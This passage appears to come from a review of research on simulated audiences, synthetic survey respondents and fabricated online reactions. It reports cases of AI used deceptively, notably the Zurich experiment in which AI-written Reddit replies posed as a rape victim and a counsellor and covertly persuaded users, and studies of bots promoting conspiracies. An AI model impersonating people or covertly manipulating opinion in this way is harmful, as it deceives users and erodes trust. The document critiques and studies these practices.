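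Passing a test is even weaker evidence if the generator was designed to pass it. *CARD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates discussions about credit cards, measures its threads on the same twelve properties, and rewrites comments until the tests find no difference or it has tried seven times. With gpt-5.4-mini, this raised the number of tests passed from seven to eleven, after the model had written almost 90,000 candidate comments. The paper warns that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two distributions are equivalent.

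The twelve properties also leave out what the comments say about the subject. They include how often people disagree, but not what they disagree about or which side has more supporters. A generator could in principle pass on all twelve while reversing every opinion real users expressed. *CARD* explicitly leaves matching the topics and claims in real discussions to future work. The properties also don't include whether a reply makes sense. For example, in ThreadPDG's version of the gaming discussion, one user answers a question with "Thanks, that clears it up!"

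ThreadPDG also imitates a real thread under the same post, so it can't forecast reactions to news that nobody has discussed yet. Besides the thread's reply structure, it uses notes that its planner makes on every real comment, including the comment's point, purpose and tone. The model that writes the new comments works from these notes. The Collective Turing Test similarly gave its models the structure and comment lengths of real threads, so they only had to fill in the conversation. It didn't test whether models can predict who would speak, to whom and for how long.

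### What readers made of the threads

Yu and colleagues also showed pairs of threads to 436 people, with one real and one generated thread under the same post. Participants could pick the thread they thought was real or say they couldn't tell. By majority vote, they failed to distinguish ThreadPDG's threads from real ones in 78.7 percent of pairs.

This percentage can't be compared directly with the 39 percent in the Collective Turing Test. A pair counted as "not distinguished" if the votes for the generated thread and the votes for "cannot distinguish" together outnumbered the votes for the real thread. A typical pair had 15 judges. If they all picked among the three answers at random, about 91 percent of pairs would count as not distinguished. If they guessed only between the two threads, half would. The percentage therefore depends partly on how readily people admit that they can't tell.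 Each system was judged on at most 80 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points, and only ten of those pairs were about news.

Comparing the systems is more revealing, because the same rule applied to all of them. Participants failed to distinguish OASIS from real discussions in 61.1 percent of pairs and SynthPAI in 58.7 percent. Both simulators failed almost every statistical test, with repetitive comments and the wrong reply structure. ThreadPDG did far better on the tests, but with readers it scored only about 18 points higher than OASIS and 20 points higher than SynthPAI. The readers were relatively careful, since the researchers had removed everyone who finished the eight pairs in under two minutes.

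Readers are even less able to notice that a thread has the wrong mix of opinions. Suppose that 70 percent of a railway's passengers are angry about the fare rise, but only 50 percent of the agents in a simulation are. Someone guessing whether five comments come from passengers or agents does best to answer "passengers" if at least three are angry. This happens in 84 percent of real samples and 50 percent of simulated ones, so the strategy is right 67 percent of the time if both kinds are equally common. With 100 comments, a similar strategy would be right about 98 percent of the time. But it requires knowing that 70 percent of passengers are angry, and a person scrolling through a thread doesn't know that.

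Deceiving a casual reader is therefore much easier than representing the public. A few natural-sounding comments are often enough, even if the opinions in them are wrong, because the reader has nothing to compare them with. A synthetic audience meant to represent the public has to get the opinions right, but its writing can be stiff. If 70 of its 100 comments objected to the fare rise and all 100 were obviously machine-written, the set would still be quite useful to the railway company, though useless to someone faking public opinion.

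## Using a simulated audience to forecast real reactions

Even a perfect simulation of a comment section wouldn't show an editor what readers think, because people who comment can differ from those who read and say nothing. When Nan and colleagues had a model guess who had commented on their news items, whole categories of user were missing. Some of the public reaction to an article is also only a reaction to its headline, because some people share stories without opening them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an estimate that 59 percent of links shared on Twitter were never clicked, and a study of more than 35 million Facebook posts in which people forwarded about 75 percent of news links without clicking on them first.

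The railway's fare rise shows how far comments can be from opinion. If a share *q* of readers is angry, and angry readers are *k* times as likely to comment as the others, the angry share of the comments is

*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

If 70 percent of the comments are angry, the share of readers who are angry depends on who comments. It is 70 percent if angry readers are as likely to comment as other readers, 54 percent if they are twice as likely, and 19 percent if they are ten times as likely. The comments look the same in all three cases, so simulating them more accurately doesn't help. To estimate how many readers are angry, the company also needs information about the readers who don't comment.

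A simulated comment section could still help a newsroom decide how many moderators a story will need. An editor who wants to know what readers think would do better to simulate a survey, in which every agent has to answer. Several teams have checked such simulations against real polls.

### Simulated surveys

In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, answered "Not Really" to the question of whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers. They found two kinds of error. Simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

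Both errors could have the same cause. A model that gives almost every member of a group the group's most typical answer removes disagreement within the group and widens the gap between groups. Suppose 55 percent of a railway's older passengers and 45 percent of its younger ones oppose the fare rise. If every agent gives its group's majority answer, all the older agents oppose the rise and none of the younger ones do. If the two groups are the same size, total opposition is 50 percent among both the real passengers and the agents, so the company would get the overall figure right but wrongly conclude that only older passengers object.

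Verasight, a company that surveys real people, found that language models made large errors for subgroups when simulating American political polls. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Verasight's first report, in which models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and for voting intention in congressional elections by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 percent of people did. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples could come within four points of the overall result on frequently asked political questions, but the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

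Accuracy also depends on how often pollsters have already asked a question. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, replicated popular industry methods for Verasight. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on congressional voting, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This is a serious problem for forecasting reactions to news, because a model can't have learned from earlier polls about a story that has just broken. Giving the system live news didn't help, and neither did newer models or combinations of models.

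Increasing the audience from 500 to 5,000 agents didn't help much either, reducing the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A random sample of 500 has a typical sampling error of about 2.2 points on an evenly split question, and a sample of 5,000 has about 0.7. If a model also has a constant bias of 6.6 points, the combined error is √(6.6² + 2.2²) ≈ 7.0 with 500 agents and √(6.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 6.6 with 5,000. A company that advertises thousands of agents is therefore reducing only the smaller part of the error.

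Detailed demographic personas can even make simulated answers less accurate. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that the survey platform Prolific compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans. Simulating people one by one from their demographics tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall result. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 70,000 simulated answers with the World Values Survey. Adding up to eight attributes, such as age, religion and income, did not clearly improve accuracy overall and considerably distorted the results for some small groups. The study used two small models, one of them old, but its result fits Park and colleagues' finding that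 predictions from demographics alone are barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer.

Verasight and Prolific both have a commercial interest in surveys of real people, which is a reason to want tests from others, though Pew's findings agree with theirs. Verasight tried to avoid choosing questions that favoured its own side. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, it invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025 and put them to 2,000 American adults. The simulated samples failed to match people's answers on political and non-political subjects alike.

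### Predicting the effect of a new headline

An editor often has a narrower question, such as which of two headlines will do better. A model that gets the level of trust wrong might still predict the difference between them. Feroz and Kunst tested this with ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, which they tried to make more acceptable to conservatives.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words in ten headlines with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act". Each of 176 conservative participants rated all ten headlines, some in the original version and some in the milder one. The researchers then created a simulated reader for every participant, with the same age, gender, race, trust in the media, cognitive flexibility, strength of conservative identity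 and familiarity with each topic.

The second experiment had 348 participants, about half of them liberals. This time o3-mini could rephrase the whole headline, and its version of the Civil Rights Act story described a change "viewed as permitting discrimination". The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Rephrased: people | Rephrased: simulated |
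|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Milder words had four clear effects on simulated readers, but none of these effects was distinguishable from zero in people. The simulated effects stayed clear when the researchers tried five other OpenAI models. An editor who relied on the simulation would have adopted a change with no detectable effect on people. Rephrasing did affect people, and the simulation predicted its effect on trust fairly well but overestimated its effect on perceived bias by more than a factor of two.

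The simulated readers did rank the options correctly, preferring rephrasing to milder words on every measure. This suggests that a simulation can be better at ranking options than at showing whether any is worth adopting.

The models were less reliable at predicting which people would respond to rephrasing. Among people, rephrasing worked best on those who distrusted the media, while the models predicted the strongest effects among those who identified most with their political side. Liberals trusted the rephrased headlines slightly more, but three of the six models predicted that they would dislike them. In the first experiment, people who were one standard deviation more familiar with a topic rated its headline 0.87 points more trustworthy, but for simulated readers the difference was only 0.03.

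The setup may explain part of the exaggeration. People read the headlines one at a time, while the model received all ten in one prompt, where differences in tone could stand out more. A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side did find the milder ones slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 on a scale of 0 to 100). So people can notice the milder wording when they compare versions, although news readers see only one version.

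### Predicting how comments change minds

Agents on a simulated platform influence one another, so the simulation also has to predict how people change their views in response to others. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested one exchange in isolation. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants gave their position on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, gave their position again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models did the same, with one agent per person. Each agent received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer.

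The average error in predicting the second answer ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68 and GPT-5.2 at 0.73. These are considerable errors for agents that already had the person's first answer. A simple baseline for comparison is a program that just repeats the first answer. Its average error equals the average amount people changed their answers, and it would be fairly hard to beat because people often didn't change them at all.

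Averages hid much of the error. Anyone who validated GPT-5 Mini by comparing averages would have judged it almost perfect, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its predictions differed from people's answers by only 0.01 points on average, the best result of the six, but its typical error for one person was 0.82 points, the second worst.

The agents also changed their positions more often than people did, but usually by a single point, whereas people mostly kept their positions and occasionally moved a long way. The agents' rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Wording also affected the agents. Gemini agents that received the statement in favour of a basic income lowered their support by 0.54 points, while those that received the opposite statement barely changed. People moved by similar amounts whichever statement they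 received.

When the agents had to invent their own first answers from the personas, all six models produced too few strong opinions, and their second answers were then wrong as well. The demographic and personality details didn't consistently help even when the agents had the real first answers. Pohl and colleagues conclude that a simulation needs people's actual starting positions, which many platform simulations lack.

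Even if a simulation starts out accurate, errors can build up because each round begins with the positions the agents produced in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. If every round turned 10 percent of the remaining strong opinions into moderate ones, only about 35 percent of the strong opinions would be left after ten rounds. The study covers a single round, so it doesn't show how fast simulations drift in practice.

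### Testing changes to the feed

Platforms can also use simulated audiences to forecast the effects of a redesign. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 agents based on American survey respondents. Each run had 10,000 steps, and at each step an agent could post about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody. They tested six changes that others had proposed for improving political discussion, running each five times.

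Without any changes, the agents mostly followed members of their own party. Only about 8 percent of links crossed party lines, which gives an E–I index (the share of links between groups minus the share within them) of −0.84. Attention was also very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83. The coefficient is 0 when every account has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one account has them all.

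Ordering recommended posts by time instead of popularity lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.51, but it didn't reduce the partisan split and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Promoting posts with signs of empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised the share of cross-party connections to about 13 percent, but concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Showing agents more posts from the other party had little effect, as did hiding users' biographies or their follower and repost counts. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come from the basic structure of platforms, in which emotional reposting determines who gains followers, and not mainly from recommendation algorithms.

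They tested none of this on real users and present the results as a starting point for further research. Half of their unmodified feed was popular posts from accounts the agent didn't follow, so an algorithm still shaped what agents saw. The partisan split persisted when the platform picked those posts by time instead of popularity, which supports their argument, but the personas could have caused the split. Michailidis and colleagues later used the same survey and got far more cross-party links just by deleting partisan statements from the personas.

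Larooij and Törnberg made their changes more extreme than a company would, so they treat the effects as upper limits. The effects are upper limits only if the agents respond as people do. Their agents posted and reposted about as often with the chronological feed as before, but earlier research they cite found that such feeds often reduce engagement among real users. Because the simulation doesn't model boredom, it can't show whether people would stay on the improved platform.

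*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* includes one comparison with people. Its 13,835 agents each received 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers replaced some posts with verified news and varied how many news posts there were, where they appeared and who seemed to have posted them.

| Change to the feed | Reactions to news per feed | News as share of all reactions | Compared with people |
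|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% | – |
| Two news posts inserted | 0.23 | 7.6% | Yes |
| Four news posts inserted | 0.36 | 12.0% | Yes |
| Two inserted, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% | No |
| Two inserted near the top | 1.62 | 40.8% | No |

The researchers compared the simulation with a 2024 YouTube experiment, in which raising the share of news in recommendations by 12 percentage points raised the share of news in what people watched by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points per point of added news. The simulation's gains were 1.33 with two posts and 1.11 with four, which the researchers regard as close agreement.

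But this is an easy test. Agents that reacted to posts at random would score 1.0, because news would make up the same share of reactions as of the feed. The result for four posts is closer to 1.0 than to the YouTube figure. Watching a video is also a different behaviour from liking a post.

The largest effect, from moving news to the top, may be due more to how language models process a feed than to how people read one. Without any changes, 70 percent of the agents' reactions went to the first three posts, whatever they were about. If those reactions were spread evenly, any two of the three posts would get about 47 percent, which is more than the 41 percent that news got in the first and third positions. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the model receives the entire feed as one text, and language models are known to favour some positions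 in a long text. The researchers advise caution about the size of this effect.

The researchers also created 15,000 agents but excluded the 1,165 that never reacted to anything. On a real platform, users who never react are still part of the audience an editor wants to reach.

Other researchers have run experiments on real feeds. Some worked with platforms to test chronological feeds or to reduce content from like-minded sources, and others reordered people's feeds with browser extensions. Simulation teams could use these results as benchmarks, preferably making their forecasts before they see the outcomes.

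### Where a wrong forecast does little harm

The best argument for simulated audiences is that they can narrow down ideas before anyone pays for a real test. Feroz and Kunst cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, though they usually exaggerated their size. The models reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of effects that depended on a second factor. These results are too poor for simulations to replace experiments, but simulations could be good enough to decide which experiment to run first.

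Suppose a newsroom has 20 ideas for presenting a story, of which four would work. A simulation that passes 70 percent of the good ideas and 30 percent of the bad ones will pass about eight on average, three of them good. The newsroom can then test eight ideas on readers instead of 20, and more than a third of its tests will succeed instead of a fifth. But the simulation also rejects about one good idea, and the newsroom won't learn that it would have worked. That is acceptable for headlines, but less so if the rejected idea was the only clear warning about a health risk.

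Simulations are also useful for generating specific hypotheses to test, such as the prediction about celebrities. They also let a platform try out a feed that might make people more hostile, without exposing anybody to it. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose low-cost quality checks for this early stage, so that a team can find out whether a model is suitable before paying for survey data.

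*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups, starting with the party's purpose. A party that wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue needs a discussion among real people, whatever the stakes. Models tend to agree too readily, slip out of their assigned roles and lose minority views, which are often the reason for holding a focus group. If the party only wants to compare messages, the requirements depend on how serious a mistake would be.

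| Cost of a mistake | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Invented personas are acceptable |
| Moderate and mostly reversible | Scheduling or drafting answers to common questions | Agents built from data about real voters, with corrections from real people |
| High | Paid advertising or targeting | Corrections from real people, then human focus groups or experiments before launch |

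These rules are sensible, but they have gaps. Building agents from real data doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a tool can fail on a new question after succeeding on familiar ones. Novelli and colleagues do warn that simulations become unreliable after a scandal or a change of leader. The lowest category can also be riskier than it looks. In their example, a party tests three messages on simulated swing voters, and the third attracts little interest. If the party drops it at that point, it has used a brainstorming exercise to make a campaign decision without any voter hearing the message.

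Cheap simulations also create problems inside an organisation. Novelli and colleagues describe "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. They expect campaign staff who get answers within hours to hold fewer real focus groups and gradually lose the skill of interpreting them.

### What companies promise

Some vendors recommend simulation in cases where Novelli and colleagues would require real people. The sales page *Audience Simulation vs Focus Groups* offers hundreds or thousands of connected personas and recommends them especially for hard-to-reach audiences, sensitive material and high-stakes decisions. AnthroSim's *For Political Organizations & Policy Teams* advertises simulated town halls as a "zero-risk environment" for finding failures in a political message, but a campaign that trusts the results can still offend real voters.

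Marketers already mix simulated and real respondents. EMARKETER's *For marketers, synthetic audiences are the new focus groups* describes a study of children's attitudes that quoted Jordan, a 13-year-old simulated by a language model, as saying, "People are getting lazy about friendships." The study credited the quotation to an "AI child". The remark is believable, but it isn't evidence that any 13-year-old holds that opinion.

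The outside tests by Verasight and Prolific are discouraging for this industry, but they cover general methods, so a vendor can still claim that its own product is better. To support that claim, it would have to publish forecasts for a range of new stories before people react to them, then report all the results, including the failures. An accuracy figure based on well-known polls wouldn't be enough, because simulations already do best on those questions.

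A wrong forecast can also affect the opinion it was meant to predict. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), an interview by Laura Karpas, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer back to the public. If simulated passengers accept the fare rise, for instance, a minister might announce that most people understand the need for it. Real passengers who are angry could then conclude that they are in the minority and keep quiet.

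## Experiments on what fabricated reactions do to readers

Fake comments about the fare rise could change whether a passenger thinks the rise is fair, how many other passengers she thinks are angry, and what she does, such as sharing the story or signing a petition. One can change without the others. A passenger may conclude from a thread that most people accept the rise and still oppose it herself, and someone may upvote a popular comment without having any opinion about trains. Many experiments measure only one of these outcomes, so it is easy to conclude more from them than they show.

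### Votes and like counts

In the best-known experiment on votes, *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave false positive or negative ratings to some comments on a real news site similar to Reddit, then tracked how users rated those comments afterwards. Random assignment was essential because a comment with many votes may simply be a good comment. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

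On that site, fake positive ratings made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely. If 50 out of 1,000 readers would normally vote a comment up, 66 would do so after the manipulation. Final ratings rose by 25 percent on average. Fake negative ratings had no such lasting effect, because users corrected them.

The researchers attribute these effects on behaviour partly to changed opinions of the comments and partly to more people voting, on a site where users tended to vote up anyway. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about the news. Herding also varied by topic, and it may be weaker where people can judge quality for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016), a study of likes for video on demand, tentatively suggests that outside information about a product protects buyers from being swayed by ratings. If the same holds for news, false votes should matter most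 when readers can't yet check a story elsewhere.

Like counts seem to have little effect on whether people believe a headline. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines and their own likelihood of sharing them, both from 0 to 10. Each headline appeared with no likes, shares or comments, or with low, medium or high numbers of them. The numbers had no significant effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.19) or willingness to share (p = 0.07).

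This null result is fairly informative because each level of engagement received about 5,250 ratings. If ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of about 0.16 points between two levels. But participants saw the engagement numbers outside a real platform, so the numbers may have seemed arbitrary, and participants only reported whether they would share a headline. On a platform that ranks posts by popularity, false likes can also determine which stories people see.

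Credibility labels did influence participants. Some saw ChatGPT's rating of the headline, and others saw a media bias classification from the service Ground News. ChatGPT's labels produced the largest increase in willingness to share. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's did.

### Comments under a story

Comments change readers' impressions of public opinion more reliably than they change readers' own opinions. In *Science by social media*, participants read a post that either supported or disputed climate science, followed by comments that agreed or disagreed with it. The post affected their belief in global warming. Critical comments reduced support for the post and made participants think that fewer readers agreed with it, while favourable comments did the opposite. But the comments had no direct effect on participants'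 views of climate change, except among those who read carefully. People scrolling through a feed may not read carefully.

The content of comments also matters more than how many there are. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* reports that the numbers of likes, retweets and comments on false headlines did not affect perceived consensus, which is participants' estimate of how many other people would find the headlines reliable. In a second study, which showed actual comments, perceived consensus averaged 54.8 when the comments endorsed the headlines and 44.8 when they discredited them. The published differences imply an average of about 49.4 without any of these cues, so endorsing and discrediting comments moved it roughly 5 points each way.

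Telling participants directly how earlier participants had judged the headlines had a much larger effect, with averages of 61.2 for endorsement and 32.4 for rejection. This is unsurprising, since they were repeating information they had just received. Participants who saw comments had to infer public opinion from a few examples, which many evidently did.

Someone faking public opinion can exploit that inference. In the University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl found that only a few comments of the kind used in astroturfing were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion. They also tested three ways of warning people beforehand. The only one that worked was refuting the same arguments that the forged comments would later make, and its effect soon faded. A platform would rarely know those arguments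 in advance.

In theory, a false impression of public opinion could still affect behaviour through a spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and so make their view look even rarer. However, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a 2025 study in several countries, suggests that the link between perceived opinion and behaviour is often weak. Researchers told people how many of their compatriots believed in climate change, and most of the outcomes they measured did not change. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, the message raised participants' estimates of public belief by 10.8 percentage points. People in the main study therefore probably registered the information without acting on it, although the follow-up used different participants. The message was also true, and the study doesn't show what months of misleading comments would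 do.

### Awards from apparent humans and bots

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether approval from strangers changes what people do on Reddit. They selected posts and comments by 2,442 relatively inexperienced users in 12 general-interest forums and randomly assigned the users to nine groups. One group received nothing. Users in the other eight received an award worth a dollar, with a short message that either praised their logic, empathy or moral integrity or explained that the post had won a lottery. The awards came from accounts that either appeared human or were obviously bots, though all of them were automated.

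Recipients were more likely to reply to accounts that appeared human, but no award made them contribute more over the next 12 hours. Those who won a bot's lottery wrote less, and in a less positive tone, than the control group. When an apparent human praised a user's moral integrity, the user's later contributions received more votes.

These few effects may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of tests they ran, but reported uncorrected results. They compared eight kinds of award with no award on nine measures of activity, content and impact, a total of 72 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce 3.6 significant differences on average, and the researchers reported four. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of moral praise disappears under stricter tests.

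The experiment may also have missed real effects. Some recipients probably never noticed their award, and Reddit changed its notifications halfway through. An earlier experiment with larger groups found that anonymous awards encouraged people to write more. The team avoided politics and didn't measure anyone's opinions. They considered having GPT-4 write a public comment with each award but dropped the idea because its comments were too generic and repetitive, so the results cover symbolic approval and not generated replies.

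### One bot among other people

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly by asking 1,265 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they believed political statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation. Participants then saw three responses to the same statement and could revise their rating. In the control group, all three came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a language model that had been told whether the statement was true, searched a collection of news articles for evidence, and adapted its argument to the participant.

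Participants moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot present and 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper swaps the two figures, but the text and charts match the order given here.) The difference is about half a standard deviation, a considerable effect for a single message.

The researchers had told all participants that they might meet a bot. Afterwards, 51 percent of those who met one said they had, compared with 22 percent of the control group. If people who noticed nothing still answered yes 22 percent of the time, about 37 percent of those who met a bot had really noticed it. The average shift doesn't show whether they were persuaded as easily as the rest.

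The experiment also can't show what made the bot persuasive, because it replaced an ordinary participant, who might be wrong and offer no evidence, with a source that was always right and cited the news. A well-informed human, or a bot that treated everyone the same, might have done just as well. Such conversations don't always favour the truth, either. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that several models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories.

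Proma and colleagues report that the bot also changed whom participants chose to follow, but this result is less certain. Each participant followed three accounts, and the researchers scored how far those accounts' ratings were from the truth, from 0 to 4. They left out the most accurate account, which was the bot if the participant followed it. The other two accounts averaged 1.55 in the group with the bot and 2.02 in the control group.

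This scoring rule would produce a gap in favour of the group with the bot even if nobody preferred to follow accurate people. Suppose everyone follows people at random, and those people's ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 4. If someone follows the bot and two people, the rule removes only the bot, and the two people's ratings average 2. If someone follows three people, the rule removes the most accurate one, and the other two average 2.6.

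A bot can also change what people say. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, added a bot to ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare, where it raised arguments nobody had mentioned. In their second experiment, groups raised 17.4 different arguments on average when the bot appeared as a moderator and 15.4 without it. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference. The bot was less effective when it posed as an ordinary participant. In that role, it increased the number of arguments per participant in the first experiment but not in the second. Participants' opinions were not the main outcome, so the wider range of arguments is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

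### The University of Zurich experiment

The most controversial experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies under 1,061 of these posts.

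According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the models wrote 16 drafts, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say they checked every reply for harmful content.

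According to the moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. One gave a detailed, invented account of being abused at 15. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

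The draft reports that personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-aligned ones 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human replies.

When the researchers disclosed the experiment, they apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important, that telling users beforehand would have made the study impossible, and that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments. The moderators replied that users had come to talk to people and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anybody. That approach avoids the harm, but it can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

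Other researchers criticized the experiment. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on users trusting that they are talking to people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even when those are low.

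Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The moderators also say that the researchers replaced the value-based arguments in their approved plan with personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

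After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they also apologised.

Ethics aside, the results are weak evidence. Only the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply was randomized. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, and their 3 percent average includes hasty replies, whereas every AI reply was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The AI could also invent experiences to suit its argument, so a poster persuaded by an AI claiming to be a rape victim may have responded more to the false identity than to the reasoning.

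The researchers also left out 583 posts that were later deleted, 55 percent of the total. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 replies earned roughly 70 deltas, or 15 percent. If none of the replies to deleted posts had persuaded anyone, the rate for all 1,061 would be under 7 percent, which is still above the human average but by a much smaller margin.

A delta is a public gesture that people can make for a single good point or out of politeness, so it doesn't measure belief. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. The posters had also invited disagreement, unlike most news readers.

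The draft also reports that no user ever suggested that AI had written the replies. But the forum's rules discourage users from accusing each other of this, and Reddit had already removed some of the accounts before the moderators' announcement. Since the experiment added only one reply to each discussion, it did not test the effect of a fake crowd.

### One good argument or many voices

A fake comment section could persuade readers through an argument in one of its comments or through the number of people who seem to agree. Most research on AI persuasion concerns arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found in experiments with 18,978 conversations that AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, mainly because the AI could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the human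 experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Comments under a news story are usually short, and readers can skip them, so they leave little room for that advantage.

Persuasion is also much weaker when people haven't set out to debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The experiment lasted long enough to resemble ordinary use, but each person talked to one chatbot in private, so it can't show what happens when dozens of apparent strangers agree.

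A few recent experiments vary the number of voices. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people chatted with three GPT-4o agents. In one version, all three opposed the participant throughout. In another, two switched from support to opposition, one after the other. This comes close to testing the effect of the number of opponents, but three opponents can also raise more arguments than one.

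*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group. People were less willing to adopt ideas from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance shrank when agents made up a large part of the group. Suspicion may matter less when many members agree, or people in such groups may have had few human ideas left to adopt.

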